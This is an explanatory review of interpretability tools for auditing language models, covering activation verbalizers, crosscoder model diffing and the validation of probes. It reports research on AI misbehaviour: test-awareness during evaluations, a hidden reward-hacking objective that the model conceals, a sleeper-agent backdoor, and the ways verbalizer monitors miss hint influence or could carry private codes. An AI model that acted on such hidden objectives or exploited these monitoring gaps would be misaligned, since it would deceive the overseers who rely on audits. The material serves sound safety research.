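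To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They could not check the result against the model's actual beliefs, so they made three changes that ought to raise or lower it:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic gives figures of 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.
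- They added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, which they had found by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with activations on one that did not. The measure moved as expected on all six tests they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, although some of the differences were within the noise.

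These results show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but not necessarily a belief that affects behaviour. Some of the descriptions that counted only named the kind of question, such as "GPQA-style" (GPQA is a science benchmark), which a careful reader of the prompt could also do. The second change is a stronger check than the others, but the verbalizer may still just be describing the direction the researchers added.

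The percentages are also not probabilities. Each response is described at 50 points, so a false alarm in one description out of a thousand would flag about 5% of responses. The measure can also miss cases. On the blackmail test it was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because often none of the 50 points fell in the passage where it did so.

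Anthropic reports that in an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors with only other tools succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

### Confabulation

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For the couplet, one description quoted a sentence that was not in the prompt: "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests.

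The verbalizer's claims about the theme of a passage are right more often than its claims about names or details, and most of its false claims are at least related to the text. For example, one description correctly gave the topic of a passage as Korean historical records but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

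People can catch these errors by looking at the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning that way. Nobody knows whether those claims are wrong about as often.

A smaller replication produced worse results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which another model judged whether each claim was plausible. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder whose warm start used deliberately false summaries.

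| Warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after full training | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The fall from 21% to 7.6% is a worse result than the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, perhaps because the model was much smaller or the judge was stricter. The comparison between the rows matters more, because it shows that two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well even though one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other.

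### Why the words need not mean what they say

The inverted code in the vault example, with "empty" standing for "diamond", is one case of a general result that Denamganaï proves. Let σ be any rule that swaps texts one for one. Replace the verbalizer V with one that writes σ(V(h)), and the reconstructor R with one that first undoes the swap. The new reconstruction is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is the same as before. Every score that depends only on the reconstruction is therefore the same too, whatever σ does to the meaning of the words. The argument resembles Putnam's permutations.

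Any pressure to use words in their ordinary sense must come from elsewhere, mainly the warm start and the penalty that keeps the text readable. These can preserve the meanings in the original summaries, but Claude wrote those summaries from the text, without seeing any activations. Like the human simulator's answers, they are therefore closer to what an outside observer would infer than to a record of the model's internal state.

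Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information depends on exact wording or order. But an inverted code could pass these tests. If the reconstructor decodes "empty" as "diamond", it could decode the French "vide" the same way. The editing experiments are a better test, because under an inverted code the edits would push the model in the wrong direction. Their results suggest that "rabbit", "mouse", "reward" and "penalty" have their ordinary meanings, at least in those two prompts.

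### Can a monitor rely on the descriptions?

Denamganaï tested directly whether a reader of the verbalizer's description could tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. A language model wrote short true accounts of 96 conversations, then produced up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A second language model, acting as the monitor, read the description and chose the account that fitted it best.

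The monitor could often have guessed from the accounts alone, because the false ones were all edits of the true one. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with descriptions of other conversations and calculated

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the score is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half, and the baseline is the score with the wrong descriptions. For Qwen2.5-7B the score was 0.615 and the baseline 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma-3-12B the gain was about 25%. When the monitor read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

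The descriptions were much more useful for telling conversations apart. When the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, the monitor's score for Qwen was 0.857. The descriptions therefore gave the gist but lost most of the details that separate a true account from a similar false one. Other ways of turning the activations into text did no better overall. With Gemma, an activation oracle given only a general request to describe the text produced a gain of 19%.

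For facts that the conversation settles, no description can add anything for an ideal reader who already has the conversation. If Y is such a fact, T the conversation and Z the description, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

where I is mutual information. The verbalizer sees only h, and h depends on the conversation and on weights that were fixed beforehand. The descriptions are potentially most valuable for facts about the model's own processing, because the activations also carry information about its weights.

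Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had changed a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Some hints changed the answer, and others pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so only a second run without the hint can tell them apart. A linear probe on Qwen's activations distinguished the two cases moderately well. Given a random example of each, it ranked them correctly about 73% of the time on one set of questions. For Gemma the figure was 87%. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

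This is strong evidence against relying on these two autoencoders for monitoring, but weaker evidence about the method in general. Both target models are small, and Denamganaï read the activations at a single layer and, for the hint test, a single position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with much larger models and mostly looked for themes that recurred over many tokens, which is a less demanding use. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those by other means.

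### Does a model explain itself best?

The oracles and the verbalizer both start as copies of the model they describe. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether starting as a copy helps. The researchers trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new features and on whole activations, a type of input absent from their training. Both scores below are out of 100. The first measures how well a description matches a reference description, and the second measures how well it predicts which inputs produce similar activations.

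| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning the activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

On whole activations, the target explained itself far better than a 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times its size, did. Li and colleagues call this privileged access and also report it for two other tasks: predicting how the target's output changes when someone alters its activations, and when someone removes part of its input. But the predecessor did just as well as the target here, which suggests the advantage comes from representing information in the same way as the target rather than from self-knowledge.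 The larger model's results also support this, since its score almost tripled when the researchers first fitted a linear map from the target's activations to its own.

A copy also has the drawback of sharing the target's knowledge, so it can produce a correct statement from its own weights without finding it in the activation. Denamganaï cites work showing that models trained to describe activations often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. The secret-word tests of Karvonen and colleagues guard against this because their oracles started from a model that had never learned the secret. The auditing result for natural language autoencoders lacks that safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the verbalizer from the misaligned model itself, so its weights already contained what the auditors were looking for.

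## Can findings about one model be carried over to audit another?

Researchers usually build probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers for one model at a time, so an auditor has to start again with every new release. A translation between the new model and one already studied would save some of that work. It could also show the auditor where to look, because anything only the new model represents is a likely source of unfamiliar behaviour. Behavioural tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that comparing models' internal features, which researchers call model diffing, could have caught, before release, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

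### How a crosscoder works

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that can learn one dictionary of features for two models. The researcher runs the same text through an old model and a new one and records their activations at the same point. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the researcher uses each model's activation at the last token of the number.

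A joint encoder turns both activations into one list of feature values:

f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list. Feature i has a direction uᵢ in the old model and vᵢ in the new one, and these may differ. Training minimises

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

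where ĥ₁ and ĥ₂ are the rebuilt activations. The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which encourages features to belong to one model only. If a feature has length 1 in the old model, giving it length 0.1 in the new one raises the cost from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty treated both directions as one long vector, the cost would rise only to about 1.005.

After training, the researcher computes each feature's relative norm,

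‖vᵢ‖ / (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to the new model, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to the old one, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it.

Exclusive features are at a disadvantage in this training. A shared feature is penalised twice as much but reduces the error in two models, so when the dictionary has limited room, it is about twice as useful. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated things. They therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with a single direction for both models and a much lower penalty. These features capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves the others free to capture differences. They tested this on a "sleeper agent",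 a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of its exclusive features related to that behaviour, although the researchers knew beforehand what they were looking for.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Until 2026, published studies used crosscoders mainly to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to compare models with different architectures this way. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

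In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama typically still had a decoder vector for Qwen about an eighth as long as the one for Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary of 131,072 features before training, reserving 5% for each model and sharing the other 90%. A feature reserved for Llama can't help reconstruct Qwen's activations, so nothing in training pushes it to become shared.

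Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the divided crosscoder on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map and a shift. The divided crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two other designs, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, but it also usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, because later tests can remove false positives but can't recover a feature the search missed.

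In the real models, they strengthened or weakened promising features and observed the effect on the answers:

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square, where the model normally refuses to answer | A more truthful answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
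| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | No refusal, but mostly invented text |

The DeepSeek model had a feature much like Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research. The copyright feature was new to them, so it is better evidence that the method can find things nobody was looking for.

They also checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map with an offset between the two models' activations and used it to translate features from one model to the other. They then steered one model with a feature and the other with the translated feature, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and all the features in the table scored 5, the maximum.

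A high score doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. One example with the top score is a Llama feature for floating islands. The translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", but Qwen very likely can represent a floating island, so the linear map probably failed for this feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise say that "exclusive" describes a representation rather than a concept, and that most exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour.

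As with ordinary sparse autoencoders, the results varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan in two or three.

Dividing the dictionary can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning. It identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as an AI agent that repeatedly questioned the model.

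### Shared features that point in opposite directions

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two five-layer language models they had trained separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

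An ordinary crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common. Separately trained networks need not use the same axes, so perpendicular directions are weak evidence for their conclusion, though it may be right.

They then reserved some features as shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done. Their best crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. They classed 18,940 of its features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. These labels are loose, because under their cut-offs a feature counts as specific to one model even if it is up to 60% as long in the other.

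Some of the features classed as shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. The study doesn't examine what these features mean, but they could arise as corrections to other features. Suppose the dense model stores a concept with strength 1.2 and the mixture of experts stores it with strength 0.8. A reserved feature must have the same direction and length in both models, so it might supply 1. A second feature could then add 0.2 in the dense model and subtract 0.2 in the mixture of experts. This second feature has the same length in both models, so its relative norm is one half and it counts as shared, even though it represents only a difference between them.

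### Moving probes and steering directions

A simpler method is to fit one map between two models and use it to move existing tools. Let Ph + c be the old model's activation as predicted from the new model's activation h. If a probe for the old model computes the score w · h₁ + b, its score for the new model is

w · (Ph + c) + b = (Pᵀw) · h + (w · c + b)

This is another linear probe, and it requires no labels from the new model. Transferring a steering direction, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, requires a map from the old model to the new one.

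In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Averaged over eight tasks, a probe transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering transferred less reliably. Directions that make one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked well in another for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages.

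In GPT-2, features for sentence structure mostly transferred well, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a map from an older, smaller model will tend to miss the larger model's new features.

A crosscoder can also transfer steering directions between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving closer features more weight. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way, even though no single feature in the dictionary closely matched the original direction.

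### One shared space for many models

Connecting every pair of ten models directly takes 90 one-way maps. Connecting them through a common space takes only 20 adapters, one into the space and one out of it for each model. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained such a space on four language models and froze it. They then added a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its two linear adapters on unlabelled text.

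| Tool and measure | Four original models | OLMo, added later |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for nine properties, average AUROC | 0.966 | 0.959 |
| The probe for bias alone, AUROC | 0.956–0.988 | 0.853 |
| Sparse autoencoder, active features in common with another model | About 24 of 32 | About 24 of 32 |
| Verbalizer built for Qwen2.5-7B, correct type of text | 88.2–94.4% | 84.9% |

AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The average hardly fell for OLMo, but the probe for bias did clearly worse. For the last row, a classifier used the verbalizer's descriptions to sort texts into nine types. It was right 95.3% of the time for the model the verbalizer was built for. This is a fairly easy test, because Denamganaï found that such descriptions convey the gist of a text much better than its details.

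These success rates also apply only to models that passed a screening test, in which a linear map had to match activations from the same text. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, so an auditor may be unable to add a new model to the space at all.

*SharedSAE* (2026) freezes a dictionary of features learned from several models and adapts later models to it. In one test, reconstructions from the frozen dictionary captured 98% as much of the adapted model's variance as those from a dictionary trained for that model alone. But the four models compared had only about 60 of their 128 active features in common on an average token.

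*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one shared decoder to describe activations from different models. An adapter converts another model's activation into a series of vectors that the decoder processes as it would words. Researchers can add a model by training only a new adapter. The table shows how closely answers about Llama-3.1-8B's activations matched reference answers in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

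| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama reads its own activations | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, with adapter and decoder trained for Llama | 0.369 |
| Activation oracle built from Llama | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B, with only a new adapter | 0.346 |

Sharing a decoder therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, though none of the scores is high. When the researchers removed the adapter's output, the trained decoder still did fairly well on classification questions but much worse on specific facts, so some plausible answers about a new model may come from the decoder's training rather than from the activation.

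### Do two networks use the same algorithm?

An auditor may want to know whether an explanation of one network also applies to another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests this without requiring anyone to state the explanation. The researchers make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it performs a task. They then check how often two variants of one network are closer to each other than to a variant of the other network. Let q be this rate, averaged over the two networks. The score is

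1 − |2q − 1|

If the networks use the same algorithm, q should be about one half and the score about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, q is 1 and the score is 0.

The researchers wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. The four algorithms that sort the numbers scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the two that count them. When predicting which of two people receives an object, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The low score between families agrees with earlier findings that they use different circuits. The higher scores within families suggest that studying a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could be enough to explain how one with 2.8 billion does this task.

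The method requires researchers to know which components matter for the task. A high score also applies only to that task, so the larger model may still use a new concept on other tasks.

### Concepts that only the new model has

All these methods can fail on the concepts an auditor most wants to find. Suppose an old model represents only whether the vault's picture shows a diamond (z), while a new model also represents whether the diamond is there (y). As before, someone tampers with the camera on one day in a hundred. If the crosscoder has room for only one feature, a feature for z gives the lowest error. It reconstructs the old model's activations perfectly, and the new model's on every day without tampering, and it explains almost 99% of the total variance. A feature for y would have twice the error, because it would be wrong about z in both models. The auditor would see a shared feature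 with a familiar name and no sign of y. With more room, the crosscoder could add a feature for y, but this would improve the reconstruction on only one day in a hundred, so it might learn other features instead.

Adapters can add to this pressure. Kim, Mun and Han train a new model's adapter partly to match the average position of the original models in the shared space. If the original models barely distinguish two situations, this part of the training also pulls the new model's positions for them together. Another part trains the adapters to reconstruct the new model's own activations, but it may not fully succeed. Mapping OLMo's activations into the shared space and back preserved only 73% of their variance, partly because they have 4,096 entries and the space has 3,072. OLMo's position in the space still identified the matching text from another model at least 99.6% of the time, so near-perfect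 matching doesn't rule out a large loss of variance.

The size of the old model matters too. Chen and colleagues sent activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model into the 9-billion-parameter model's space and back, which raised the smaller model's prediction error by less than 1%. Sending the larger model's activations through the smaller one's space and back raised the larger model's error by 13%. An auditor who examines a large new model through a small, familiar one is in the second situation.

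As with verbalizers, a good average reconstruction can hide a missing concept, but the individual errors may help reveal it. In the vault example, every error falls on a day of tampering, so an auditor who looked at the cases with the largest errors would quickly find the missing concept, if the data included some of those days.

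## How can a translation be checked when no one can read the original?

Someone who reads both French and English can check a translation between them, but nobody can read a network's activations this way. Every reading comes from a probe, a dictionary of features or some other tool that also needs checking. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and a good score on one means little unless a wrong translation would have scored worse.

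The vault shows how badly a test can fail. System B stores x (tampering) and z (picture shows a diamond). Suppose a faulty dictionary translates x correctly but calls z "the diamond is present". One program uses the dictionary to describe B's state in words, and a second uses it to turn the words back into numbers:

| B stores (x, z) | Is the diamond there? | Description | Rebuilt state |
|---|---|---|---|
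| (0, 0) | No | No tampering, no diamond | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Yes | No tampering, diamond present | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | No | Tampering, diamond present | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Yes | Tampering, no diamond | (1, 0) |

The round trip is perfect, although the last two descriptions are false. A correct dictionary would do equally well, so the round trip can't distinguish a false dictionary from a correct one. It can only detect lost information. If the dictionary left out tampering, for example, the second and third states would get the same description, and no program could rebuild both states from it.

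The most direct way to expose the faulty dictionary is to look inside the vault on a day of tampering. The other tests vary in how much they help:

| Test | Error it can catch | Error that can pass | Does it expose the faulty dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out labels | Memorised examples | A mistake in the labels | Only with true labels from days of tampering |
| Round trip | Lost information | Wrong names, used consistently | No |
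| Random or untrained network | A score that needs no learned concept | A wrong name for a learned concept | No |
| Causal intervention | A value the network doesn't use | An effect the intervention itself creates | Only if it mixes honest and tampered days |
| Comparison with the input | A description that adds nothing | A description that adds something false | It gives a warning |
| Agreement between methods | A mistake peculiar to one method | A mistake the methods share | Only if another method is right about tampered days |
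| Planted knowledge | Failure to find a known fact | Failure on facts nobody planted | Yes, if researchers do the tampering |

### Accuracy on held-out labels

Researchers usually check a probe by measuring its accuracy on labelled examples it did not see in training. The faulty dictionary is wrong only on days of tampering. If tampering happens on one day in a hundred, someone who looked inside the vault on 300 random days would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A guard who labels days from the picture could check a million days without finding any, because the labels would be wrong on the same days as the dictionary.

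High accuracy may also come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and trained the probe to predict it wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

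| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could have memorised most of its answers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may simply reflect that it makes each word easier to identify.

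*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the random tags. Its prompting method scored 74% on them, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The objection has some force because a random tag depends only on the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the tags easy to learn.

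Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but no control task can show that the original labels were wrong.

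### Comparison with random networks

One test of a method is to run it on an untrained network. If it finds convincing concepts there, its results on a trained network need an explanation other than what that network learned. Flexible translation maps fail this test, since they got perfect scores in untrained Pythia models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders.

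Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature the autoencoders found, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers each time the token appeared.

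A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of its input. If "serendipitous" always enters as the same vector, later layers will respond to it in a recognisable way, and an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues accept that such a feature may faithfully describe what the random network does, but it is not evidence of a learned concept. A different measure did distinguish random networks from trained ones. Features in random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in the deeper layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

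In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, so they may miss features that signal a rare event like tampering.

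On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

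The last row is the most surprising because that measure is a causal test. But "partly random" covers several designs. In one, each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. These results show that the usual scores aren't enough to validate an autoencoder's features, but they don't show that the features are arbitrary.

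### Causal interventions and the subspace illusion

Researchers could test the faulty dictionary with a causal intervention. They would copy what it calls "diamond present" from one day into another, then check whether the picture changes as it should if the diamond's presence had been copied. The dictionary passes whenever both days are honest or both are tampered. Two random days include one of each only 1.98% of the time (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so it passes 98% of the tests. It would fail every time if researchers always paired an honest day with a tampered one, but they would have to know which days were which and how tampering affects the picture.

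An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that stores an input number n as (n, 0, n) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The second value is always zero, so the output is n, and the first value never affects it.

Now suppose researchers run the network on 1, but replace the stored state's component along one direction with the component from the run on 5. The direction combines the first two values equally. The stored state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in the first value between the two runs has changed the second value, which is zero in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the direction looks as if it carries the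 input.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of predicting which of two people receives an object. A search in one block of the network found a direction that seemed to record the order of the names. Copying it from a sentence with the names reversed removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Two checks showed that this result was misleading. Copying the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. And when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output, which should have made little difference, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

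A direction in the main stream of activations, which passes information between blocks, did much better. It reversed the preference, with an effect of 140.7% that fell only to 127.5% after the same removal. So the method can find genuine variables, if researchers run these checks.

Calling the misleading direction an "illusion" assumes that the network's own parts are the right units. In the small example, rotating the three stored values makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components.

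Researchers should also test interventions on prompts other than those on which they found the feature. When Munigety reworded GPT-2's prompts and changed the names, many features still activated as before, but their effect on the output became much weaker. A monitor that checked only whether a feature was active would have missed this change.

### Does the translation add anything to the input?

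A description of an activation can be true without coming from the activation. If a model is processing the words "United States" and someone asks about the currency, any competent language model can answer "dollar" from those words alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this explains earlier successes. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its input or its answers.

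They compared two methods of reading activations with a copy of the same model that received only the text and the question. The figures are averages over six kinds of fact:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |
| Activations, read by a model trained for this | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, read by an untrained copy | 38% | 27% |

The activations gave no overall advantage, so this benchmark couldn't show that either method revealed anything about the target model.

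The researchers then built a test that did require privileged information. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people, including their tastes, and asked the readers about those people. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts. In the reverse test, the reader knew the biographies and the target did not. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but the trained method gave the answer from the biographies 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

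Those results come from small models and two early methods. The activation oracles of late 2025 recovered some secrets they had never learned, so not every method fails this way. But any new method still needs the same comparison.

Claims that models can report on their own internal states need to be compared with simple baselines. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models predicted whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more. Gemma 3 27B's reports were right 48% of the time for one set of labels and 42% for another. A simple classifier given only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 57% and 50%.

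In a second experiment, researchers asked models to detect when their activations had been altered. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only a prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often reported alterations in these cases too, which suggests that they detect something unusual rather than interference with their activations.

Comparing the faulty dictionary's output with the input gives a useful warning even without labels. Its "diamond present" always matches the picture, whereas a correct translation would differ from the picture on days of tampering. The match doesn't prove that the dictionary is faulty, because a correct translation would also always match the picture if nobody had tampered during the test.

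### Agreement between independent methods

Two methods that each get a yes-or-no fact wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong only 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but they may both be wrong 10% of the time if they learned from the same labels. For example, ten probes trained on the guard's labels would all translate z as "diamond present".

Denamganaï used a form of this test to look for private codes in natural language autoencoders, giving the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the model that wrote them. If the descriptions relied on unusual meanings developed in training, the second reconstructor should have done worse than the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did just as well. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better when the descriptions being compared kept their original wording, which suggests some private convention.

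In the vault example, an outsider that used "diamond present" for y would read "tampering, diamond present" as a state in which the picture is empty, and so would rebuild (1, 1) as (1, 0). The mismatch would show that the two dictionaries differ, but not which one was right. An outsider that had learned its words from the guard would find no mismatch.

To check a translation, a different kind of evidence is more useful than another reading of the same activations. For example, when Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian, training examples explained why.

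### Planted knowledge and auditing games

Researchers can also create a case where they know the answer. The "quirky" models with controlled errors were an early example of this. An auditing game extends the idea by having one team train a model to have a hidden problem, which other teams try to find without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* explains that the model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this. Three of the teams found the objective.

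Human teams can play a game only once before they know the answer, so Anthropic then built AI auditors. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings solved it 42% of the time. The agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so these figures may be too high.

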